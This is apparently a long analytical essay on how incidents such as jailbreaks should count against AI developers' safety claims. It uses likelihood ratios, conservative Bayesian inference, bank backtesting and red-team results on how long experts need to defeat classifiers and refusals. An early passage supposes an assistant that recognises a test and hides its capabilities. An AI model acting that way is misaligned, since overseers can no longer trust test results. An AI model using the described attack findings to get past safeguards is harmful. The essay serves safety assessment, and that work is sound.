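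A developer may also have time to respond before failed safeguards make the top claim false. Clymer and colleagues simulated all safeguards failing suddenly after someone publishes a universal jailbreak. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because a novice may need months to prepare an attack. A developer that strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month therefore keeps the top claim true, even though every claim about the safeguards has failed. They warn that this would probably not work for attacks that take only a few days.

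Conversely, a small incident can undermine much of a safety case if it affects an assumption that several branches share. In the tree by Clymer and colleagues, all three main branches rely on tests of the model, and therefore on the assumption that it behaves the same way in tests as in use. xAI admits in its framework that a model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, intentionally or not. Suppose an engineer finds a transcript in which the assistant identifies a request as a test and hides what it can do. Nobody has been harmed, but the developer no longer knows which test results to trust, so all three branches need new evidence, whereas a confirmed virus might have affected only one.

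### "We never claimed that"

After an incident, a developer may reply that it never claimed what the incident disproves. Anthropic gave this reply in the dispute over Fable 5. It pointed out that when it released the model, it had warned of jailbreaks, including universal ones that people would probably find eventually. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a narrow jailbreak as proof that Anthropic was wrong, because the warning was public and came before the incident.

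Despite the warning, an incident could still undermine other statements Anthropic made. Anthropic said that it aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to detect successful attacks quickly. It also said that its strategy makes the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use. If an amateur found a universal jailbreak in an afternoon, Anthropic would have missed its aim of making them expensive. If the jailbreak then circulated unnoticed for months, the monitoring would have failed too.

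The defence also fails when the safety argument depended on the claim, even if nobody wrote it down. Suppose a hospital lets a chatbot answer patients' messages at night without a nurse, and the chatbot tells a man with chest pain to rest until morning. The night service was safe only if the chatbot could recognise emergencies, and the hospital now knows that the chatbot sometimes cannot. The vendor may be right that it never promised this ability, and that may determine who pays compensation, but the hospital still has to change the service.

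### Narrowing a claim after the event

Restricting a claim can be an honest response to an incident. Goodenough's example is to stop using the system under certain conditions, which narrows the claim and also reduces the risk. Suppose a developer claims that its agent refuses harmful tasks in every language, and someone then gets past the safeguards in Welsh. The developer can limit the claim to English and switch the agent off in other languages until it has tested them. If it limits the claim but leaves the agent running in Welsh, the new claim may be true, but it no longer supports a top-level claim about all users.

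xAI's treatment of its own limit on dishonesty is a doubtful case. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI wrote that the MASK results of its model Grok Code Fast 1 did not raise serious concerns, because it expected people to use the model for coding and not as a general assistant. The post objects that the published limit applied to every model, whatever its use. An exception for coding models might be reasonable, since MASK does not test coding. But xAI would have needed to write the exception into the limit before it saw the results, and to explain why dishonesty matters less in an agent that writes software.

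A developer who corrects a claim should also keep a record of the change. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping a resolved defeater in the safety case, with a note on the original problem and how the developer dealt with it. Later reviewers can then see how often the developer has narrowed the claim. Each exception may be reasonable, but after enough of them, no successful jailbreak would count against the claim that the safeguards stop jailbreaks. A reviewer can guard against this by asking the developer, at each revision, to name an incident that would refute the new version.

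A routine policy update can also make a claim too vague to refute. xAI kept both numerical limits when it revised its framework in December 2025 (xAI, 2025), but in the June 2026 version it promises to keep risks within "acceptable levels" and gives no figures for how it decides whether to accept a risk (xAI, 2026). The new version has some advantages. It requires a full risk assessment at least once a year, and it considers expert red-teaming as well as benchmark scores, which may be better than relying on a limit that a model could meet while lying 49% of the time. But outsiders can no longer use test results to show that a model exceeded what xAI promised, as they could when the limit was 1 in 20.

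### Claims too vague to refute

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without extra safeguards to prevent it from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group read the policy as requiring these safeguards for any model with that rating.

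OpenAI replied that a model needs these safeguards only if it can also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model could not. It called the policy's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the wording did not look ambiguous. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* adds that OpenAI announces the safeguards in the report's introduction but concedes on page 29 that they may not appear to meet the policy's standard.

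The release refutes the process claim that OpenAI follows its own policy on the Midas Project's reading, but not on OpenAI's. This ambiguity doesn't clear OpenAI. If nobody can say which releases would break a rule, a company's record of never breaking it is no evidence of safety. Such a claim is unsupported until the developer settles what it means.

Until then, reviewers can ask which reading the safety argument depends on. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to carry out sabotage. But OpenAI also said that it has no definitive way to measure this ability and relies on substitute tests. This leaves its clarified claim open to an undercutting defeater, which is that the model may have done badly on the substitute tests and still be able to work alone for long periods.

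California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with fines that can reach millions of dollars. The law makes these promises more reliable, but it also gives companies a reason to word them loosely. A regulator could counter this by requiring each framework to include examples of what would count as a breach. If OpenAI's framework had included the example of a model with high cyber risk and low autonomy, both sides would have known before the release whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed the extra safeguards.

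## Measuring how strongly an incident counts against a claim

Most claims about AI systems allow for some failures, so an incident usually makes them less believable without proving them false. How much less believable depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the incident if the claim is false divided by its probability if the claim is true.

A ratio of 10 means the event was ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so it counts against the claim. An event with a ratio of 1 was equally likely either way and is no evidence about the claim, and an event with a ratio below 1 supports it.

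Bayes' rule turns the ratio into a new level of confidence. The rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that the claim is false, after the event = odds before the event × likelihood ratio

Someone who is 90% confident in a claim puts the odds that it is false at 1 to 9. An event with a ratio of 10 makes those odds 10 to 9, which lowers confidence in the claim to 9/19, or about 47%.

A claim that a failure never happens gives that failure a probability of zero, so a single failure makes the ratio infinite. *From Hume to Jaynes* (2025), a paper on the logic of induction, contrasts this with estimating a success rate. Suppose a system succeeds 999 times and fails once, and nobody knew anything about its reliability beforehand. The estimated chance of success on the next try is 99.8%, compared with 99.9% without the failure.

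### A harmless bypass

Suppose a developer claims that at most 1 in 1,000 casual attempts to get past its chatbot's safeguards succeeds. The rival hypothesis is that 1 in 10 succeeds. A tester with no special skill makes five attempts. One gets the chatbot to write a rude limerick that it should have refused, but nobody is hurt.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. For five attempts, this is about 0.005 if the claim is true and 0.41 if the rival is true, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 82. The odds that the claim is false therefore rise from 1:9 to about 82:9, and confidence in the claim falls from 90% to about 10%. This calculation favors the developer because it uses the highest success rate that the claim allows. It has no term for damage, so the limerick's harmlessness doesn't affect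 the result.

The result does depend on whether the bypass was real. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that somebody mistakenly reports a success when all five attempts fail. The ratio for an unconfirmed report is then only about 8, and confidence falls to 53%. Confirming the report takes a few minutes and makes the evidence ten times as strong.

### The missing count of attempts

Now suppose people had made 10,000 attempts by the time somebody succeeded and posted the limerick on social media, and its readers don't know this. At least one success was almost certain under either hypothesis, so the ratio is close to 1 and confidence stays at 90%. The table shows the cases in between.

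| Attempts made | Chance of at least one success if the claim is true | Chance if the rival is true | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in the claim, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 41% | 82 | 10% |
| 100 | 10% | almost 100% | 11 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | 1.6 | 85% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.0 | 90% |

The post could look the same in every row, so a screenshot without a count of attempts is hard to weigh. The poster's own count is not enough, because people who fail rarely post about it. Someone who succeeds on the second try may be one of thousands who tried.

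The developer is in a better position because it has logs. Ten thousand attempts should produce about 10 successes if the claim is true and about 1,000 if the rival claim is true, so anyone who can count both attempts and successes can easily tell the two apart. A developer that dismisses a bypass as one lucky prompt among many should be able to report how many prompts were tried.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that repeating a harmful request can be enough to get an answer judged successful. The researchers put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small open model, without any jailbreak, and none succeeded. They then collected 100 answers to each request, with the same wording and an ordinary setting for randomness. For half of the requests, a second AI model judged at least one answer successful.

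The same experiments show that the count of successes can be wrong too. A cruder method, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, gave a success rate of 100%. Nguyen and colleagues found an even wider gap when they translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three models. The success rate was 96.0% by the crude method and 2.7% by the AI judge. In 31 of 50 answers that they checked by hand, the model had only translated the request back into English.

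Differences of this kind also make it hard to say which of two systems is safer. A technique that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once if the tester allows 90 tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about relative safety rest on success rates that aren't meaningfully comparable.

### A fatal crash

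In another hypothetical example, a company claims that its self-driving cars cause 1 death per 100 million miles, and the rival hypothesis is that they cause 3. After 120 million miles, the cars have caused one death.

The expected number of deaths is 1.2 if the claim is true and 3.6 if the rival is true. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for rare, independent events, gives the probability of exactly one death as *m* × e^(−*m*), where *m* is the expected number. This probability is 36% under the claim and 10% under the rival. One death is therefore about 3.7 times as likely under the claim, which raises 90% confidence in the claim to about 97%.

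Confidence in the claim rises overall despite the death, because the cars also drove 120 million miles without the additional deaths expected under the rival. That record favours the claim by about 11 to 1. The death counts against the claim by 3 to 1, because deaths are three times as frequent under the rival. Dividing 11 by 3 shows that the evidence as a whole favours the claim by about 3.7 to 1. Confidence had reached 99% just before the death, which lowered it to 97%.

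If the same death had occurred after only 10 million miles, it would have lowered confidence from 90% to 79%. At about 55 million miles, it would have left confidence unchanged. Two more deaths within the 120 million miles would also have lowered confidence to 79%.

So a limerick can lower the probability of one claim from 90% to 10%, while a death lowers the probability of another from 99% to 97%. The death is far worse, but the company's claim allowed for it, whereas a success in five attempts was very unlikely if the chatbot developer's claim was true. However, the calculation uses only the number of deaths. As with the missed tumour, the details of the crash could still count strongly against another of the company's claims.

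### The traffic light test for banks

Since the late 1990s, bank supervisors have used a test that counts failures and ignores their size. Some banks use their own computer models to calculate how much capital they need against trading losses. Each day, such a model forecasts a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1 day in 100. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the international standards for banks, defines any day with a larger loss as an "exception". The supervisor counts the exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year. Up to four put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone, and ten or more in the red zone.

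The test is meant to check how often losses exceed the forecast, so a loss one dollar above the forecast counts as much as a loss ten times the forecast. The count doesn't measure damage, since a bank could stay in the green zone even in a year when a single day's trading ruined it.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists the probability of each count for accurate and inaccurate models. Dividing one probability by the other gives the likelihood ratio. In the table, the inaccurate model's forecast is too low on 3 days in 100, and the ratios come from unrounded probabilities.

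| Exceptions in 250 days | Probability if the model is accurate | Probability if it is inaccurate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.7% | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 4 | 13.4% | 7.2% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 6.7% | 10.9% | 1.6 |
| 7 | 1.0% | 14.9% | 15 |
| 9 | 0.1% | 11.6% | 140 |

The amber zone starts where the ratio passes 1, and the evidence of a fault grows from weak at five exceptions to strong at nine. The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off works well. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of the inaccurate ones in the table. With a cut-off of seven, they would reject only 1.4% of accurate models but accept 37.5% of the inaccurate ones. The supervisor therefore raises the bank's capital requirement step by step in the amber zone, and in the red zone it may also forbid the bank from using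 the model.

Two of the Committee's rules would suit AI developers. First, if a bank cannot calculate its loss or its forecast for a day, that day counts as an exception, so a bank gains nothing from gaps in its records. Under a similar rule, a chatbot developer could not report that a week had no exceptions if that week's logs were missing. Second, a bank must document and explain every exception.

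Trading days are easier to count than jailbreak attempts, though, because a bank knows how many there were. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) also assumes that exceptions on different days are independent, whereas jailbreaks come in clusters because people copy a prompt that works.

A bare count of failures also omits their type. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that can fail in two ways, such as a car's safety monitor that brakes needlessly or fails to brake. If the log records failures without their type, an assessor may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. A chatbot's classifier can also fail in two ways, by blocking a harmless request or letting a harmful one through, so a developer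 should count them separately.

### Where the starting confidence comes from

How confident someone ends up depends on their starting figure, and critics of Bayesian methods object that a figure such as 90% is arbitrary. After the limerick, someone who began 99% confident in the developer's claim is still 55% confident, while someone who began at 50% is down to about 1%. But both can accept the ratio of 82, so they can agree on how strong the evidence is even though they disagree about the claim.

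Other measures of evidence lack this advantage. Barrett and colleagues describe one that subtracts the confidence before the evidence from the confidence after it. By that measure, the limerick counts 80 percentage points against the claim for someone who began at 90% confidence and 44 for someone who began at 99%. They note that experts have to supply the probabilities for all such measures, and that nobody has set a general threshold for how much evidence is enough.

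The choice of rival is harder to defend. The limerick's ratio falls from 82 to about 10 if the rival is that 1 in 100 casual attempts succeeds, and to 2 if it is 1 in 500. A developer could pick a rival so close to its own claim that no incident would seem to matter. It is better to use the lowest failure rate at which the developer would have to change the system, and to write that rate down before any incident. The Basel Committee lists results for four degrees of inaccuracy, so the reader can see how much the results depend on the choice of rival.

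### Conservative Bayesian inference

Both worked examples assume that the true failure rate is one of two values. But it could be any value, so a full Bayesian calculation needs a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible rate before the evidence comes in. Hardly anyone can justify a whole distribution, and when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the prior.

Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and other researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have worked on conservative Bayesian inference. In this method, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this limit". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method finds the one that leads to the least favourable conclusion about the system.

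Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and a hypothetical company aims to be 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets this goal wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The worst case assigns the 90% probability to a car that only just meets the goal, and the other 10% to a car only just worse than a human, the unsafe car that is hardest to detect. Reaching 95% confidence then takes 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence in the goal needs 476 million such miles. A well-known study by the research organisation RAND, which used no prior knowledge, arrived at 275 million.

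A single death changes the worst case. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets the goal, but has not said by how much it might beat it. All of that 90% could therefore rest on the car being nearly perfect, and a death is overwhelming evidence against that, because it would be almost impossible with such a car. For a stricter claim of about 4 deaths per billion miles, the conservative method requires 3.88 billion miles with one death among them, compared with 1.15 billion for a calculation that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand.

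In the crash example, if assessors can say beforehand only that they are 90% confident in a rate of at most 1 death per 100 million miles, their worst-case confidence after the death is practically zero, not 97%. If they can also show that the death rate cannot be lower than 1 per 200 million miles, the worst case is 89%. The method is sometimes too pessimistic to settle a decision by itself, but an assessor can use it to find which missing piece of knowledge matters most.

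Zhao and colleagues warn that the most pessimistic prior for one question, such as the average failure rate, may not be the most pessimistic for another, such as the chance that the rate is below a limit. An assessor who reuses it could therefore get an answer that is too optimistic.

### A failure followed by a fix

After an incident, the developer usually repairs the system, so it is unclear how much of the earlier record still counts. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this question for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. The goal was 99% confidence that the software fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. With no prior knowledge, this takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure.

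Suppose the software fails on the 1,000th demand and engineers fix the fault. One option is to treat the repaired software as new and restart the count of successes from zero. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, recommends this as the conservative choice, because a repair can introduce a new fault and nobody can put a limit on how bad that fault might be. This option seems strict because it gives no credit for the 999 earlier successes.

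But restarting the test ignores the failure. An early failure suggests that the software is poor, or that the problem is harder than its makers thought. If the repair has made the software neither better nor worse, the software can fail once and still pass only if the test totals 6,635 demands. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired software must therefore pass another 5,635, more than the original test required. After a failure on the 4,602nd, it must pass only 2,033 more. An assessor who worries about both bad repairs and poor quality can require the full original test or the rest of the 6,635 demands, whichever is longer.

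Littlewood and Wright add that any system will eventually pass if its developer repeats the same test often enough, even without fixing anything. A developer might patch its chatbot after each failed red-team exercise and publish only the last, successful one, so readers again need to know how many exercises came before it.

### Attackers who adapt

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts don't affect each other. Attackers break both assumptions, because they learn from each refusal and copy each other's prompts. Casual users might succeed 1 time in 1,000 on Monday and nearly every time on Tuesday, after somebody publishes a working prompt, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. Nguyen and colleagues caution that the formula may not fit such attacks. Even in ordinary software testing, ignoring a slight correlation between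 failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

The objection holds for long records, because a year without a known bypass is little evidence about the week after a new technique appears. The objection is weaker against a calculation about the first confirmed success, especially if the claim is about effort instead of attempts. Suppose a developer claims that skilled attackers need 2,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and the rival hypothesis is 100 hours. A red team finds one in 20 hours. If the chance of discovery is the same in every hour, the probability of success within 20 hours is about 1% under the claim and 18% under the rival. The ratio is about 18, which lowers 90% confidence in the claim to 33%. The constant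 chance is a simplification, since the attackers may well have learned from their failures during those 20 hours, but total effort at least includes the time they spent learning.

### Models replaced every few weeks

A developer may replace a model before it has much of a track record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only if they were run on the same version of the software. Under this rule, a developer would have almost no evidence after every update.

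Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the evidence about an old version still counts for a new one. Suppose version A of a car has driven the 69 million miles that its claim required, and the company then releases version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further testing. At 99% confidence, B needs another 19 million miles without a death. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, more than A did, because the assessor had direct grounds for thinking that A met its goal but knows B only by comparison with A.

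A small doubt can matter this much because nobody has said how bad the new version would be if it were worse. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for the extreme case. If the old system is known to fail on 1 in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the new system's worst-case expected failure rate is about 1 in 10, because the remaining 10% allows for a system that fails every time. A short test that rules out such drastic failures removes much of the problem, so it is worth running even when there is no time for a long one.

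Unfavorable evidence about safety may carry over from one model to the next more easily than favorable evidence. If an incident shows that a company's red team missed an obvious attack, replacing the model does not improve the red team, so the incident still counts against claims about the company's testing until the company changes how it tests.

### Events too rare to count

For the worst outcomes, there may be no failures to count. According to Littlewood, it takes about 4,600 demands without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000, and 46,000 to show that it fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000. Engineers ran a test of the larger size for the British nuclear power station Sizewell B. But aircraft flight controls have a target of one failure per billion hours, and the same confidence would require 4.6 billion hours of testing, or about half a million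 years for a single aircraft. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, also recognises how hard it is to show very high reliability by testing.

Likelihood ratios show why it is hard to test a claim that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Suppose a developer claims that its system has a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and the rival hypothesis is that the chance is 1 in 1,000. A year without a catastrophe is 0.999 times as likely under the rival hypothesis as under the claim, so it is practically no evidence for the claim. A year with a catastrophe is 10,000 times as likely under the rival hypothesis, but that evidence comes too late to prevent the catastrophe.

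One answer is to increase exposure gradually. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues on self-driving cars in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation justifies more confidence. This limits the damage while there is little evidence, but it cannot produce the millions of years of experience needed to assess the rarest events.

The other answer is to rely on early warnings, such as harmful answers that the last classifier blocks. A developer can collect thousands of these in a month, but how much they count as evidence about catastrophes depends on how closely the two are connected. If a separate, stronger safeguard covers requests about biological weapons, a thousand offensive poems are weak evidence that that safeguard would fail.

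## Whether harmless jailbreaks show that safeguards would fail for dangerous requests

Suppose the person who posted the chatbot's rude limerick had added that the same chatbot would surely explain how to make nerve gas. That comment is about dangerous requests, and to get there from the limerick one needs four premises:

- **Shared safeguard.** The safeguard that failed is the one that guards against requests about nerve gas.
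- **Transfer.** The technique that produced the limerick also works on requests about nerve gas.
- **Usefulness.** The answer would be accurate and complete enough to help someone cause serious harm.
- **No other layer.** Nothing else would stop the answer, or the person asking for it.

Each premise can be tested separately.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared safeguard | The developer relies on refusal training for every subject. | A separate classifier screens questions about chemical weapons. |
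| Transfer | Testers try the same technique on dangerous requests, and it works. | It fails on them, or works only after hours of changes. |
| Usefulness | The jailbroken model does about as well on hard chemistry questions as it does normally. | Its answers become vague or wrong. |
| No other layer | The complete product, with every safeguard on, still gives dangerous answers. | A classifier blocks the answers, or the developer bans the account after a few attempts. |

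Someone might give the premises in the table probabilities of 90%, 50%, 90% and 20%, each assuming that the premises above it are true. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 8% that this technique would produce dangerous help. The chatbot may still fail against a different technique, so a low figure doesn't show that the safeguards work.

### How long experts need to break a model

The UK's AI Security Institute has published a direct comparison between subject areas. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a universal jailbreak that produces answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. They record how much expert time the search takes.

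Xander Davies, who leads the AI Security Institute's red team, reported in a December 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the team had broken every model it had tried, but that some took far longer than others. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) gives the details.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, both attacked on biological misuse | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
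| One model attacked on two kinds of request | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Recent models from two developers, both attacked on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| A model that anyone can download and a well-defended one that runs only on its developer's servers | 20 minutes (downloadable) | 5 hours (developer's servers) |

The older model in the first row complied with 98% of the biological misuse requests under an attack that was already public. The testers had to develop their own attack for the newer model, which complied with 89% of the requests under that attack.

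Each row compares only two cases, and Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". The institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts did. It also warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer may be wrong or too hard for a novice to use.

The comparison within one model is the most directly relevant to the limerick. The testers eventually broke that model's safeguards against biological misuse, but they would not have needed five hours if the ten-minute attack had worked there too. So for that model, an easy bypass on one subject did not also get them past the biological safeguards.

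The institute's record also shows why a harmless bypass is such weak evidence. Every model breaks under expert attack, and most subjects have weaker protection than biology, so somebody will probably get a harmless bypass whether a model's biological safeguards are strong or weak. Suppose this happens to 98 of 100 models with strong biological safeguards and to all 100 with weak ones. A harmless bypass is then only 1.02 times as likely with weak safeguards as with strong ones, so it lowers 90% confidence that the safeguards are strong to 89.8%.

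The institute's newer results are about hacking. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several rounds of testing in which the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI then improved the system. In every round, the testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber attacks, often within hours. Some of these let the model carry out long tasks such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. OpenAI worked to fix the reported jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

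The testers had help that a real attacker lacks. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, and they saw at once how the classifiers labelled each attempt. So "within hours" doesn't tell us how long a criminal would need. The result also doesn't contradict FAR.AI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards held, since FAR.AI ran a different and less demanding test.

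The AI Security Institute announced no new comparison between subjects in the posts listed on its blog up to late October 2026. The gap between ten minutes and five hours therefore describes one model from 2025 or earlier, and it could be wider or narrower for a current model.

### Why protection differs by subject

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests on all subjects, but they build dedicated classifiers for only a few. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to detect messages about biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. A second model then determines what kind of threat the answer to such a message poses and blocks high-risk answers. A limerick is about none of these subjects, so it never reaches the second model, and a jailbreak that produces one doesn't show how well that model works.

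A classifier may cover only some of the requests within its subject. Among the things Anthropic lists as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers are scams that involve no malware, cheating in video games, and getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic publishes. Separate classifiers cover some of these. Someone who gets Fable 5 to help with a game cheat has therefore not defeated the cyber classifiers.

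The AI Security Institute gives two reasons for the differences. Companies put more effort into defending some subjects than others, and subjects with few harmless uses are easier to defend. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to make a biological virus more dangerous. But security staff break into their own employers' systems as part of the job, so a classifier strict enough to stop every attacker would also block security staff.

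Greater intelligence does not make up for missing safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance.

OpenAI's system card for the GPT-6 models reports how often each model resisted a set of jailbreaks. OpenAI describes the cyber result as a measure of the model's refusals, which are one of several layers of protection. OpenAI's tests indicate how much of the protection in biology can come from the other layers.

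| Subject | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| Cyber attacks | 59.0% | 91.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals were weakest in biology, but when the institute tested a complete system, biology was the subject that took longest to break. The comparison is loose, because the two tests used different models and the jailbreaks for one subject may have been harder than those for another. Still, a product can be well defended in biology even if the model's own refusals there usually fail. A technique that beats such a model's refusals on other subjects may well beat its refusals about biology too, but it would still have to get past the product's classifier.

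The figures for Astra, released in September 2026, are much better in all three subjects. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) attributes the improvement to new training techniques. Bypassing Astra's refusals would be more surprising than bypassing its predecessor's, so it would be stronger evidence against a claim about refusals.

Safeguards aren't uniform within biology either. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on, using requests it thought the system should refuse. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of them, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When SecureBio tested Sol, it noted that the answers that got through varied considerably in risk. A bypass on a mild biology question is therefore closer to the dangerous requests than a bypass that produces a limerick, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards would fail for the most dangerous ones.

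### Whether the technique carries over

A direct test of whether jailbreaks transfer would collect techniques that work on harmless requests and try each on dangerous ones. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, gathered 28 jailbreaks from the company's bug bounty, government red teams and academic papers. They applied jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models and used Anthropic's latest biology classifier to assess the exchanges.

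Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifier. A few complex ones got through 52% to 92% of the time, but reduced the model's ability by about a third. The exception was an automated attack that the AI Security Institute published in February 2026. It got past the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced the models' ability by less than 5%.

Many of these techniques came from people who were trying to defeat safeguards against biological weapons. If most of their techniques fail against the classifier, a jailbreak found through harmless requests will probably fail too. However, Anthropic already had the bug bounty reports and may have used them to improve the classifier, so a technique new to the company could work better than these 28 did.

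The automated attack shows that a dedicated classifier can fail almost completely. But the institute designed the attack to defeat classifiers, and a harmless bypass of a model's refusals isn't evidence that such an attack exists.

### Whether the answers would be any good

A jailbreak can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse, but the answer may be useless. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) without asking for anything dangerous. They trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, then jailbroke the models and marked their answers. Accuracy fell by as much as 92%. A developer could have concluded from this that a jailbroken model is often too impaired to be dangerous.

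That conclusion no longer holds for the best models. Zhu and colleagues measured how much worse Claude models did on five sets of science questions under their 28 jailbreaks. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost 7.7% with no limit on its thinking. The researchers recommend that developers stop relying on this loss of ability in their safety cases.

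OpenAI got a similar result for hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, with OpenAI's best automatically discovered jailbreak and 83.6% without it. The AI Security Institute's jailbreaks of the same system also appeared to leave its hacking ability intact.

Jailbreaks still reduce a model's performance on some tasks. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that require more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment with an agent, a selection of jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40%. Their main results also come from multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark than a laboratory procedure and less like what an attacker would need. They took the best result from ten ways of asking each question, so an attacker who asks only once would do worse.

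Of the four premises, usefulness is now the riskiest for a leading developer to deny. The limerick is not evidence for it, since a chatbot can write a good rude limerick without knowing any chemistry. People also count some answers as successes even though they contain nothing useful, as Nguyen and colleagues found when a model had only translated the request back into English.

### Whether another layer would stop it

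OpenAI tested its best automatically discovered jailbreak with and without the other safeguards. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of CyberGym tasks, as mentioned above. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further protections, on none. The jailbreak had left the model fully capable, so the drop came from the other safeguards.

Those layers also make mistakes. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the high-risk cases in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity. OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from the classifiers to keep the layers from failing on the same requests. That is a reason to expect their failures to be somewhat independent, but only a test of the complete product can show how independent they are.

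OpenAI also argues that a narrow jailbreak matters little in hacking, because a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, it writes, the effort required of the attacker rises exponentially. This is true only if failures set the attacker back severely. Suppose each new jailbreak works half the time and the attack takes 20 steps. If a single failure ends the attempt, the attacker succeeds about once in a million attempts. An attacker who can repeat failed steps needs only 40 tries on average. The argument therefore depends on whether the developer notices repeated attempts and closes the account, which OpenAI says it may do.

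In its system card for Astra, two months later, OpenAI still prioritizes widely reusable jailbreaks but also tracks narrow ones that enable an important step towards severe harm. Four private red-teaming companies found no jailbreak of Astra that both unlocked forbidden help and preserved the model's abilities. OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that helped with writing exploits in its own searches, and it then added protections against them.

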